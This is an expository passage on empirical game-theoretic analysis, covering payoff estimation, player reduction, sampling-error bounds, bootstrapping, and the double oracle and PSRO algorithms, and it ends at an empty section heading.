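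Finding an approximate equilibrium can take far fewer queries. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. One method starts with any strategy $s^0$ for Row and queries it against all $|S|$ of Column's strategies to find Column's best response $b$. It then queries $b$ against Row's other $|S|-1$ strategies to find Row's best response $r$ to $b$, for a total of $2|S|-1$ queries. In the approximate equilibrium, Column plays $b$, and Row plays $s^0$ and $r$ with probability 1/2 each.

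- Row loses nothing by playing $r$, and at most 1 by playing $s^0$, so Row's regret is at most 0.5.
- Column can't improve on $b$ against $s^0$, and could gain at most 1 by leaving it against $r$, so Column's regret is also at most 0.5.

The result is a 0.5-Nash equilibrium. With 100 strategies each, the algorithm needs 199 of the 10,000 profiles.

A regret of half the payoff range is a very weak standard, though. Payoffs in Chicken run from 0 to 7, so the limit is 3.5. All four pure profiles pass, since even mutual daring has a regret of only 2. Fearnley and colleagues prove that $2|S|-1$ queries are not always enough to reach some fixed levels of regret below 0.5. They also report Babichenko's result that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of players when every strategy a player uses must earn within a tiny fixed amount of the best response.

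These are worst cases, and real games usually have some regularity. For example, similar bids tend to earn similar payoffs. An analyst can use this regularity to estimate payoffs without simulating them.

### Estimating the missing payoffs

Regression can estimate the payoffs of unsimulated profiles by fitting a function to the simulated ones. Wellman and colleagues illustrate the simplest version by adding a bid of 0.4 to the auction. Against two bidders who play 0.3, a bidder earns 51.5 at 0.3 and 44.2 at 0.5. Averaging these payoffs gives an estimate of 47.85 for a bid of 0.4. When they simulated the profile, the payoff was 50.48.

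The error is harmless here because 50.48 is still less than 51.5, so nobody would leave the equilibrium at 0.3. But this kind of interpolation is biased. An average of two payoffs can't exceed the larger one, so the new bid can never look better than both of its neighbours. Against two bidders who play 0.5, interpolation gives 0.4 a payoff of 36.85, between 36.9 and 36.8. If that estimate is too low by as much as the earlier one, the bid actually earns about 39.5. Everyone bidding 0.5 would then have a regret of 2.7, but the interpolated table would give 0.1 and make this poor candidate look almost stable.

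More flexible models can avoid this bias. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, train a neural network to predict what each pure strategy earns when the other players use a given mixture. They then simulate more profiles near each candidate equilibrium and refine the network. This is a sensible use of simulations, since the new data can show that a candidate is not an equilibrium, but the method does not direct simulations toward equilibria the network missed.

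Sometimes the analyst cannot collect more data, for instance when only records of past play are available. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) describes a method by Shao and colleagues (2025) for selecting equilibria from a fixed set of payoffs. The method fills in missing payoffs by low-rank matrix completion, which assumes that a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of every other, so if one row is 2, 4 and the next starts with 3, its missing entry must be 6. The method also estimates payoffs conservatively, to favour equilibria that the data support relatively well.

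Cautiously assuming that missing payoffs are low can change which equilibria the analyst finds. Suppose the records of a stag hunt cover every outcome except the one where both hunters go for the stag. If the analyst assumes that the missing payoff is low, say 0, hare is always better and (hare, hare) is the only equilibrium. The analyst selects this equilibrium because the records omit (stag, stag), where each hunter would get 4 instead of 2.

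Pessimism about the payoffs of untested deviations can also produce false equilibria, since a profile may look stable only because nobody has tried the alternatives. Nguyen and Wellman therefore estimate a worst-case regret, using a high estimate of a deviation's payoff and a low estimate of the profile's own. They get these estimates from the spread in predictions among several models trained on the same data. They say that in large games a fixed dataset usually can't verify an equilibrium, so the analyst can only choose the candidate most likely to have low regret.

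If more data is available, the opposite can make sense. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies a player who learns a zero-sum game by playing it repeatedly. Its algorithm gives rarely observed entries the highest possible payoff, which makes them attractive until the player has enough observations to replace the guess with an average. In the stag hunt, such an optimistic guess would lead the analyst to simulate the missing outcome.

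### Replacing many players with a few

Another way to shrink the payoff table is player reduction, which keeps all the strategies but approximates a symmetric game of $n$ players by one with only $p$. The payoffs still come from simulations of the full game.

*Approximate Strategic Reasoning Through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games* introduced hierarchical reduction in 2005. Each player in the reduced game controls an equal share of the players in the full game. The routing study used this method to represent 4,956 computers with six players. When one player in the reduced game deviates, a whole group deviates in the full game, which is a drawback because Nash equilibrium concerns deviations by individuals.

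Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, explain how this can go wrong in a game where agents pay to create network links. If links are expensive, nobody creating any may be an equilibrium, because one agent's links achieve little. The reduced game can miss this equilibrium because its agents move in groups, and a group might build a useful network. The reduced game can also have a spurious equilibrium in which everyone keeps paying for links because the network would collapse if a whole group stopped. This is not an equilibrium of the full game, where a single agent could stop paying and still enjoy the benefits.

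Their alternative, deviation-preserving reduction, treats each player as one individual and lets only the opponents stand for groups. If $c$ lists how many of the $p-1$ opponents play each strategy, a player who uses $s$ receives

$$u^{(p)}(s,c)=u\Big(s,\ \frac{n-1}{p-1}\,c\Big)$$

where $u$ is the payoff in the full game. Suppose the analyst reduces 25 agents to five players, so that each opponent stands for six agents. If two players use A, one uses B and two use C, a player who uses A faces one opponent at A, one at B and two at C. The payoff therefore comes from a simulation with seven agents at A (the player and six others), six at B and twelve at C. With five strategies, the full game has 23,751 rows. This reduction needs 350 of them, and hierarchical reduction needs 126.

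The extra rows ensure that the reduction keeps every symmetric pure equilibrium and adds no false ones. When everyone plays $s$, a player in the reduced game compares $s$ with each alternative while all $n-1$ others play $s$, just as an agent does in the full game.

Mixed equilibria have no such guarantee. A profile in a game with $p$ players can include at most $p$ distinct strategies, so the game represents equilibria with larger supports poorly. Wellman and colleagues note that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

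Deviation-preserving reduction has done fairly well in tests. Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared reduction methods on games small enough to solve in full, and found that for any hierarchical reduction there was a deviation-preserving one with lower regret that needed fewer simulations. However, how closely its equilibria matched those of the full game varied. When they reduced games with twelve agents and six strategies to four players, the equilibrium supports differed from the full game's by an average of 0.1 strategies in congestion games but 1.6 in a simulated credit network. They computed only one equilibrium per game, so some of that difference may come from finding different equilibria of the same game.

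*Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Brinkman, 2018) reduced financial markets with up to 216 agents to four or six players, the largest test that Wellman and colleagues describe. When 216 agents are reduced to six players, each of a player's five opponents stands for 43 traders. Brinkman checked the results statistically and found that the regret due to the reduction was small compared with the variability of the models themselves. That is good evidence that the equilibria he reported are close to equilibria of the full markets. But a regret check can't rule out other equilibria that the reduced games missed, because it tests only the profiles the analyst has already found.

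## Sampling error and what estimated payoffs can prove, 2003–2023

A regret check is only as reliable as the payoffs it uses. The three-bidder auction has a single equilibrium only because, against two bidders at 0.5, the table gives 36.9 for playing 0.3 and 36.8 for playing 0.5. If a bidder's payoff has a standard deviation of, say, 30 from run to run, a typical error in an average of 10,000 runs is 30/√10,000 = 0.3, which is three times the 0.1 gap between those two payoffs.

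If the two true payoffs are the other way round, the game gains a second pure equilibrium, with everyone at 0.5, and a mixed one in which each bidder plays 0.3 about 1.3% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. An analyst who thought the auction had a single equilibrium would then have to choose among three, and a best-response search that started with everyone at 0.5 would stay there.

The true game is the restricted game with its exact expected payoffs. An equilibrium of the empirical game is spurious if it is not an equilibrium of the true game. Wellman and colleagues use two measures from information retrieval. Recall is the fraction of the true game's equilibria that the empirical game also has. Precision is the fraction of the empirical game's equilibria that are not spurious. If the auction table has the two close payoffs in the wrong order, it contains only one of the auction's two pure equilibria.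 Its recall for pure equilibria is then 1/2, and its precision is 1.

They tested this on 100 random versions of a similar auction with four goods and 27 pure profiles. With 100 runs per profile they found many spurious equilibria, and the number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000. Part of that fall came from the test itself, which counted approximate equilibria and allowed more regret when there were fewer runs.

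Counting exact matches doesn't work well for mixed equilibria. In Chicken, suppose the simulations estimate the payoff for daring against a driver who swerves as 7.1 instead of 7. The mixed equilibrium then has each driver swerve 64.5% of the time instead of 66.7%. By exact matching, the empirical game has gained a spurious equilibrium and lost a true one, even though the estimated mixture has a regret of only 0.02 in the true game and is, for practical purposes, the same equilibrium.

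Reeves proposed an early method that draws many plausible payoff tables and reports how often a profile has zero regret in them. But Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014) point out in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* that even a true mixed equilibrium will almost never have exactly zero regret in a randomly drawn table.

Vorobeychik (2011), in *Strategic Analysis with Simulation-Based Games*, gives two theorems showing that more runs help in finite games. As the number of runs grows, estimated regret converges to true regret uniformly over all mixed profiles, and the estimated equilibria converge to a subset of the true ones. With infinitely many runs the payoffs would be exact and the two sets would coincide, but with any finite number a tie can cause an equilibrium to be missed. If 0.3 and 0.5 earned exactly the same against two bidders at 0.5, everyone playing 0.5 would be an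 equilibrium of the auction. But two estimates of the same number almost never agree exactly, so even after a billion runs, 0.3 would come out slightly ahead in about half of all samples, and the estimated game would not have that equilibrium.

### The containment theorem

An analyst with 10,000 runs can't determine from convergence in the limit how wrong the equilibria might be. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) showed that a Nash equilibrium of an empirical game is an approximate equilibrium of the true game, and calculated how many samples are needed for a close approximation. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) proved a theorem that covers all the equilibria of both games.

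Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value. The proof then takes three steps:

- The payoff of a mixed profile is a weighted average of pure payoffs, with the same weights in both games. It is therefore also within ε.
- The gain from a deviation is the payoff after it minus the payoff before it. At worst, one estimate is ε too high and the other ε too low, so the estimated gain is off by at most 2ε.
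- Regret is the largest such gain, so it is also off by at most 2ε.

A true equilibrium has zero regret in the true game, so its regret in the empirical game is at most 2ε. Any profile with an empirical regret of at most 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. If $E_r$ stands for the set of profiles with regret at most $r$, then

$$E_0(\Gamma)\ \subseteq\ E_{2\epsilon}(\hat\Gamma)\ \subseteq\ E_{4\epsilon}(\Gamma)$$

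where $\Gamma$ is the true game and $\hat\Gamma$ the empirical one. An analyst who wants to miss nothing should therefore list every profile with an empirical regret of up to 2ε, and not just the exact equilibria. The list will contain every true equilibrium, and nothing on it will have a true regret above 4ε. For exact equilibria of the empirical game the limit is 2ε.

Suppose every payoff in the auction is accurate to within 0.5, so the list contains the profiles with an empirical regret of at most 1. Only two pure profiles qualify, everyone at 0.3 and everyone at 0.5. Everyone at 0.3 is a true equilibrium, because a bidder who deviates from it would lose at least 7.3 by the table's estimates, and errors can account for at most 1 of that. The estimated gain from deviating when everyone is at 0.5 is only 0.1, which could really be a loss, so the table is poor evidence that everyone at 0.3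 is the only equilibrium. To rule out everyone at 0.5, the analyst would need every payoff to be accurate to within 0.05.

### How many runs this takes

Tuyls and colleagues based their sample sizes on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If a payoff always lies in a range of width $c$, the average of $m$ independent runs satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\hat u-u|\ge\epsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2}$$

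The theorem needs every payoff to be accurate at the same time. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances. With $|\Gamma|$ payoffs to estimate, that sum is at most $2|\Gamma|e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2}$. Setting it to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c^2\,\ln(2|\Gamma|/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

The auction's heuristic payoff table has 18 payoffs. If payoffs ranged from 0 to 1 and the analyst wanted every estimate to be within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence, the formula would require 1,316 runs of each profile, or 13,160 in total. Halving the error to 0.025 would quadruple the runs per profile to 5,264. To guarantee with the same confidence that an equilibrium of the table has a true regret of at most 1% of the payoff range, the analyst would need ε = 0.005 and about 132,000 runs per profile.

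Suppose the payoff from a single run can fall anywhere in a range of 100, in the auction's own units. The 10,000 runs then estimate every payoff to within about 1.8, again with 95% confidence. That is enough to confirm that everyone at 0.3 is an equilibrium. Ruling out everyone at 0.5 would take more than 13 million runs of each profile, and even more if the true gap is smaller than 0.1.

For a given accuracy, the number of runs needed per profile grows only logarithmically with the number of payoffs. A symmetric game with twenty players and three strategies has 630 payoffs, 35 times as many as the auction, but for an error of 0.05 on a range of 1 it needs only 2,027 runs per profile, compared with 1,316 for the auction. The total still rises to about 468,000 runs because the game has 231 profiles.

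In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) distinguish the number of simulator runs from the number of random conditions the analyst has to collect. If an analyst needs market research to learn about bidders' private values, collecting those values may cost more than running the simulator. But the analyst can reuse each set of values in every profile, so the auction's 13,160 runs need only 1,316 sets. Reuse makes the errors in different payoffs correlated, but the guarantee still holds because adding up the chances of failure doesn't require independence.

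### Getting more out of each run

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest payoffs that fit in the range, those that land at one extreme half the time and at the other extreme the rest. Most payoffs vary less than that. Bennett's inequality takes the variance into account, and the number of runs it requires per profile is at most

$$2\ln\frac{2|\Gamma|}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{3\epsilon}+\frac{v}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

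where $v$ is the largest variance of any payoff in the table. In the auction with payoffs from 0 to 1, suppose no payoff has a standard deviation above 0.1, so that $v = 0.01$. For an error of 0.05, 141 runs per profile are then enough, compared with Hoeffding's 1,316. In the worst case, $v = 0.25$, the formula gives 1,404 and the analyst would do better with Hoeffding. That case is common when the payoff is a win or a loss, since a contest between two evenly matched programs has a variance of exactly 0.25.

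The analyst rarely knows the variance in advance, so Areyan Viqueira and colleagues estimate it from the same runs and add a margin for the error in that estimate. They tested the method on games from a standard generator, adding artificial noise to known payoffs. In all ten classes of game, it gave better guarantees than Hoeffding's inequality for the same number of runs, and the true regrets were consistently lower than the guarantees. However, a single noisy payoff determines how many runs every profile in the table needs. The bounds of Cousins and colleagues use each payoff's own variance, so less noisy profiles need fewer runs.

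An analyst can also reduce the variance itself. In some runs of the auction, a bidder draws high private values, which raises the payoff of any sensible strategy. Suppose the average draw in the sample is 2 above its known mean, and each extra unit of value tends to add 0.4 to the payoff. The analyst then subtracts 0.8 from the estimate. This is the method of control variates. The Michigan researchers used it to adjust profits for customer demand in their study of the 2003 supply-chain tournament. Wellman and colleagues report that it reduced the simulation needed by up to half. The method requires the true mean of the control variate, which the researchers had because they knew the distribution of demand.

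Running rival strategies on the same private values helps for a similar reason. A lucky draw tends to raise the payoffs of both strategies, 0.3 and 0.5, so much of its effect cancels when the analyst compares them.

### Dropping profiles along the way

All these sample sizes assume that every profile gets the same number of runs. Wellman and colleagues trace the alternative to 2003, when Walsh and colleagues chose which profile to simulate next by predicting how much another run would reduce the estimated error in the current candidate equilibrium. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues developed a version with guarantees, called progressive sampling with pruning. It simulates in rounds of increasing size and, after each round, drops profiles that can no longer affect the result.

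If the analyst wants only pure equilibria, the algorithm can discard a profile once its empirical regret exceeds twice the current error bound, because the containment theorem implies that the profile can't be a true equilibrium. Mixed equilibria require more caution, because a pure profile that is not an equilibrium can still be played with positive probability in a mixed one. The algorithm therefore uses iterated dominance with a safety margin, removing a strategy only if another always beats it by more than twice the error bound.

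In the auction, bidding 0.7 always earns at least 7.9 less than bidding 0.5. Once every payoff is accurate to within 3, the algorithm can discard 0.7 and stop simulating the six rows of the table that contain it. It then uses all further runs on the remaining four rows, which are harder to resolve because bidding 0.3 earns only 0.1 more than bidding 0.5 in one comparison.

In the experiments, whether pruning saved samples depended on the size of the game. In two-player random games with 30 strategies each and a target error of 0.125 on payoffs between −10 and 10, plain sampling used 28.4 million payoff samples, and pruning with the variance-based bound used 13.8 million. With five strategies each, pruning increased the number from 540,000 to 900,000. The algorithm's four rounds together would have used 3.75 times as many samples as plain sampling if it had dropped nothing, and there is little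 to drop in a small game. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues describe the savings in larger games as exponential, but they measured savings of only about half at 30 strategies. Pruning finished with smaller errors than plain sampling in every case, so comparing sample counts alone somewhat understates its value.

Pruning also fails in some larger games. The algorithm saved nothing in Grab the Dollar, where two players choose when to grab a prize and both get a low payoff if they grab at the same moment. Otherwise, a player's payoff depends only on who grabs first, so many profiles have identical payoffs and few strategies clearly beat others.

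Cousins and colleagues instead stop simulating a profile once its payoffs are accurate enough. Payoffs need more runs to reach a smaller target error, so the algorithm drops them later, but the entire table stays accurate. A table pruned by regret is reliable only for finding equilibria. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) combines the two criteria, ending sampling for a payoff as soon as either is met. In a sequential auction with six strategies, Wellman and colleagues found that the regret criterion accounted for a larger share of the savings in sampling as they tightened the target error.

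### Bootstrapping the regret

Guarantees of this kind have to hold for every game that fits the assumptions, so for a particular game they are often very pessimistic. Wellman and colleagues show this with an auction small enough to solve exactly. It has two bidders, two goods and two strategies, 0.3 and 0.7. They simulated each profile only 20 times, and the payoffs came out fairly close to the truth:

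| | True game | Estimate from 20 runs | One resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays 0.3: playing 0.3 earns | 5.68 | 5.50 | 5.85 |
| Opponent plays 0.3: playing 0.7 earns | 4.40 | 4.20 | 3.93 |
| Opponent plays 0.7: playing 0.3 earns | 1.71 | 1.96 | 1.61 |
| Opponent plays 0.7: playing 0.7 earns | 2.43 | 2.66 | 3.24 |
| Probability of 0.3 in the mixed equilibrium | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The largest error in the estimates is 0.25, but Bennett's inequality guarantees only that no error exceeds 5.63. With this bound, the regret of an equilibrium could be as high as 11.3, about twice the largest payoff in the game.

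The bootstrap, a standard statistical method that Wiedenbeck and colleagues adapted to empirical games, gives a more useful answer. For each payoff, the analyst draws 20 values at random from the 20 recorded ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The averages of these draws form a new payoff table, like the one in the last column. The analyst then computes the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table and repeats the process many times. If one run produces payoffs for several players, the analyst should resample whole runs to preserve any correlation between the payoffs.

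Wellman and colleagues applied this to the estimated mixed equilibrium, where each bidder plays 0.3 with probability 0.35. Its regret was 0.14 in the resampled table above. Over 50 resamples the mean was 0.24, and 95% of values were below 0.72. The true regret is 0.01. The bootstrap mean is expected to be higher, because regret can't be negative and almost any error in the payoffs makes a true mixed equilibrium look worse. The 95% limit is rough, since with 50 resamples it depends on the two or three largest values.

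Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested whether such limits are reliable in general. They generated thousands of games with known payoffs, added noise, found equilibria of the noisy tables and computed a 95% bootstrap limit on the regret of each. The true regret should fall below a reliable limit 95% of the time. In random four-player games with large, normally distributed noise, it did so for 92% of pure equilibria with ten runs per profile and 95% with a hundred. With the additional runs, the limits shrank from 34.4 to 1.5, on payoffs between 0 and 100. A limit of 34.4 means that the equilibrium may be worthless, which an analyst could not tell from the equilibrium alone.

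These results are encouraging, but they come from experiments, not a proof. The bootstrap also takes no account of payoffs that didn't occur in the sample, whereas Hoeffding's inequality does. Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance of earning 1 in each run and a 1% chance of losing 100, so its true average payoff is −0.01. In a sample of 20 runs, the loss has an 82% chance of never occurring. If it doesn't occur, every resample has an average payoff of exactly 1, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality would give a very wide margin because it depends on the full range of possible payoffs. So the bootstrap is a poor choice for simulations with rare disasters, such as a market crash.

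Wiedenbeck and colleagues also use the bootstrap to decide when to stop, adding runs until at least one equilibrium of the table has a 95% limit below the chosen tolerance. They compared this rule with two rules of thumb in very noisy random games, using a tolerance of 0.5. Stopping once the set of equilibria no longer changed took 79 runs per profile and gave equilibria with a mean regret of 2.64. Stopping once every average had a small standard error always reached the cap of 1,000 runs and gave a mean regret of 0.52. The bootstrap rule took 94 runs and gave a mean regret of 0.93, a good compromise but still above the tolerance. They advise collecting extra data when payoffs are this noisy.

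This stopping rule also affects equilibrium selection. It returns the equilibria that pass the test first, which tend to have less noisy payoffs or large losses from deviating. Another equilibrium might be better for all the players but need more runs to confirm, and the analyst would stop before confirming it.

### When small errors change the selection

A low regret doesn't guarantee that a second set of simulations would produce the same equilibrium, or that a different one would have similar payoffs. In the auction, an error of about 0.1 determines whether each bidder earns 51.5 or about 37 in the worst equilibrium. The size of that drop is unrelated to the size of the error: if each bidder earned 5,000 when everyone bid 0.3, an error of 0.1 could still add or remove the equilibrium at 37. The worst equilibrium of the empirical game can therefore be much better or worse than that of the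 true game, however closely an analyst estimates the payoffs.

Many other properties of a game are much more stable. Cousins and colleagues prove that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, then so is the highest average payoff that the players could achieve in any profile, because each profile's average payoff changes by at most ε. The worst equilibrium lacks this stability because, as Areyan Viqueira and colleagues point out, small changes in payoffs can add or remove equilibria.

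An analyst can still draw a cautious conclusion from the full list of profiles whose empirical regret is at most 2ε. If the auction's payoffs are accurate to within 0.5, any symmetric pure equilibrium pays each bidder either between 51 and 52 or between 36.3 and 37.3.

Sampling error can also determine which of two true equilibria is selected. In Chicken, the product of the deviation losses is 2 at both pure equilibria, so risk dominance favors neither. Suppose an analyst estimates the two drivers' payoffs separately and gets 7.1 instead of 7 for Row's payoff from daring when Column swerves. Row's loss from leaving (dare, swerve) rises from 1 to 1.1, and the product for that equilibrium rises to 2.2. Risk dominance now selects it, and Row gets 7 while Column gets 2. The same error in Column's payoff would reverse the roles. No test of regret can detect the problem, because both equilibria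 have zero regret in the true game.

In a game known to be symmetric, pooling the estimates for both drivers restores the tie, and a heuristic payoff table pools them automatically. But pooling doesn't help when the players really differ and two equilibria score almost equally.

Sampling error affects some selection rules more than others. By the payoffs of Wellman and colleagues, the small auction with strategies 0.3 and 0.7 has three symmetric equilibria, in which both bidders play 0.3, both play 0.7, or both mix, although they call the mixed one the only symmetric equilibrium. Payoff dominance and risk dominance select 0.3 in the true, estimated and resampled versions of the table. The result of replicator dynamics depends on where it starts. If each bidder initially plays 0.3 with probability 0.4, both end at 0.3 in the true and estimated games, because the mixed equilibrium's probabilities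 of playing 0.3 are lower, at 0.36 and 0.35. In the resampled table the mixed equilibrium's probability is 0.46, so the same start leads both bidders to 0.7, where each earns 2.43 in the true game instead of the 5.68 they would earn at 0.3.

An analyst can test for this by applying the selection rule to every resampled table and counting how often it selects each equilibrium, much as later evaluations of trained agents do with bootstrapped payoff tables. A split count is a clear warning, but a lopsided count is weaker evidence than it looks because all the resamples come from one original sample and share its errors. In Chicken, risk dominance would select each pure equilibrium in about half of all fresh samples, but resamples of data in which Row's payoff was estimated at 7.1 would favor Row.

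## Adding strategies by best response, 2003–2025

In the three-bidder auction, the table's only equilibrium has everyone bidding 0.3 of their marginal value, the lowest bid the analysts allowed. More runs at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 can't show whether a bidder would gain by switching to 0.2. Every empirical game has this limitation, because its equilibria are tested only against the strategies the analysts included.

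An analyst can test an equilibrium by holding all players but one to their equilibrium strategies and using a computer to search for a strategy that earns the remaining player more. With the other strategies fixed, this is an ordinary optimization problem. If the search finds a better strategy, the profile is not an equilibrium of the base game, and the gain is a lower bound on the profile's regret. If it finds none, either the profile is an equilibrium of the base game or the search missed a better strategy.

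### Training a challenger

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, trace automated searches of this kind to 2006, when Phelps and colleagues evolved new trading strategies against an equilibrium. Schvartzman and Wellman (2009) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. They studied the continuous double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, where traders can post offers to buy or sell at any time and a trade happens when two offers match. They started with published strategies. Whenever the learner found a profitable deviation, they added it to the empirical game, solved the game again and trained a new learner against the new equilibrium. When the learner found no more profitable deviations, they stopped. By then the equilibrium consisted entirely of learned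 strategies.

Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, used a learner to check equilibria that Wah and Wellman had already published. In their simulated market, 25 traders and a dealer trade a single stock. Each time a trader arrives, a coin toss decides whether the trader must buy or sell, and the trader chooses how much profit to demand. The original study had 13 trader strategies, which mostly differed in the range from which they drew that demand at random. Wright's learner could also react to current prices and the time remaining. The table gives the payoff of the better of two learning methods in three versions of the market:

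| Market | Equilibrium | Learner under the same rules | Learner free to buy or sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, rare arrivals | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 117.9 |
| 1,000 steps, frequent arrivals | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 561.2 |
| 4,000 steps, rare arrivals | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 385.1 |

Under the same rules, the learner never did significantly better than the equilibrium. Some policies looked better at first, but their advantage disappeared when Wright simulated them more. To check that the learner could find improvements, Wright trained it against arbitrary mixtures of strategies, and it beat those by 9% to 20%. So it would probably have found a gain of that size against the equilibria. It could easily have missed a gain of a few percent, and in the longest market a gain of about 10% is within the margin of error.

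The last column shows gains of 32% to 85%. The learner had an option that the other traders lacked, so these gains don't refute the equilibria. But the equilibria are evidence only about a market in which traders decide by coin toss whether to buy or sell, and real traders don't do that.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum had already turned this kind of test into a method for solving games in 2003. They wanted a plan that would hold up against an adversary who controls its costs, and they treated the problem as a two-player zero-sum game with far too many strategies to list. Their double oracle algorithm needs only an "oracle" for each player, meaning a procedure that finds a best response to whatever the other player is doing. It works as follows:

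1. Give each player a few strategies and find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
2. For each player, find the best response to the other's equilibrium strategy among all the strategies in the full game.
3. If neither response earns more than the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise, add the responses and solve the game again.

When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so the equilibrium it has found is also an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game it must eventually stop, because each round adds at least one new strategy. Ideally it stops long before adding them all, but this is not guaranteed. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, cite a 2024 proof that some sequential games take exponentially many rounds.

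Wang and colleagues give a small zero-sum example. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose both players start with only A. The best response to A is C, which earns 3. Once the game contains A and C, both players choose C, and the best response to that is B, which earns 2. With all three strategies available, both play B and neither can improve. The equilibrium's regret in the full game falls from 3 to 2 to 0.

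Regret doesn't always fall like this when a game grows. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman made the point in 2010 with a symmetric game of four strategies. The following payoffs to a player, against each strategy of the opponent, produce the regrets in their example:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
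| **Play 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Play 4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If the analyst adds the strategies in order, both players use the newest one in each equilibrium. When both play strategy 1, each earns 1 but could earn 4 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. When both play strategy 2, each earns 2 but could earn 6, so the regret is 4. When both play strategy 3, the regret is 8 − 3 = 5. Adding strategy 4 reduces it to 0. An analyst who stopped after three strategies would have an equilibrium with higher regret than the first.

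An exact oracle avoids this trap because strategy 4 is the best response to strategy 1, so it is added immediately. Reinforcement learning is less reliable because a learner that stops at small improvements could find strategy 2 first and then strategy 3.

### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017 Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind combined the double oracle algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to play. They called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a strategy in the form of a trained program that chooses an action in each situation.

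They wanted to fix a problem with agents that learn side by side. Such agents adapt to each other's habits, and then do badly with partners or opponents from a different training run. PSRO trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones:

1. Start with one or more policies per player and build the first empirical game from them.
2. Apply a rule called a meta-strategy solver, which takes the empirical game and returns a mixture of policies for each player.
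3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents who draw their policies from those mixtures. The mixtures stay fixed during training, so the learner doesn't have to chase a moving target.
4. Add the new policies, simulate the combinations that are missing from the table, and return to step 2.

With two players and $k$ policies each, a round adds $2k+1$ combinations. The loop ends when the budget runs out or when training no longer finds a worthwhile gain. Because training gives only approximate best responses, finding no such gain is weaker evidence of an equilibrium than it is in the double oracle algorithm. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the name "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a profile that no player could improve on with the computing power available.

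Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO's policies depended much less on their training partners in coordination games. They also found that its counter-strategies in a competitive game with hidden information exploited opponents without taking large risks. Later systems inspired by PSRO reached the top level of their time in a version of Stratego and in StarCraft.

### Which opponents to train against

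The meta-strategy solver determines what the next policy is trained to beat, so changing the solver turns PSRO into other methods, several of them much older. If the solver returns a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is the double oracle algorithm with approximate responses. If it weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO is essentially fictitious play, which dates from 1951. If it returns only the newest policy, PSRO is self-play. Researchers have since tried other solvers, including the evolutionary ranking method α-Rank, correlated equilibria and bargaining solutions.

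Self-play is the simplest of these, but in rock-paper-scissors it cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A Nash solver that starts with rock also adds paper and then scissors, but once all three are in the table, it returns the even mixture, which no strategy beats.

Lanctot and colleagues argued that a policy trained only against a Nash equilibrium may overfit to it. An equilibrium of a small empirical game can give zero probability to most of the policies in the table. Training never includes those policies, so the new policy may learn to beat one or two opponents but fail against the rest. PSRO then needs more rounds to find and fix the weakness. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) notes evidence that responding to Nash can be slower than adding strategies at random.

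Lanctot and colleagues' remedy was projected replicator dynamics, which updates the mixtures much as ordinary replicator dynamics does but keeps every policy's probability at or above a set minimum, so the learner faces all of them. Wang and Wellman instead run the same kind of search for an equilibrium but stop it early, once the regret within the empirical game falls to a chosen threshold. A higher threshold keeps the target further from equilibrium.

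Broader training can also miss a useful strategy, as it does in the game with strategies A, B and C. After the first round, the players have A and C. A Nash solver returns C, and the best response to C is B, which completes the game. If the players train against an even mixture of A and C instead, the best response is C, which earns 1.5 while B earns only 1.05. The players already have C, so the round adds no new strategy.

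### Judging a set of strategies

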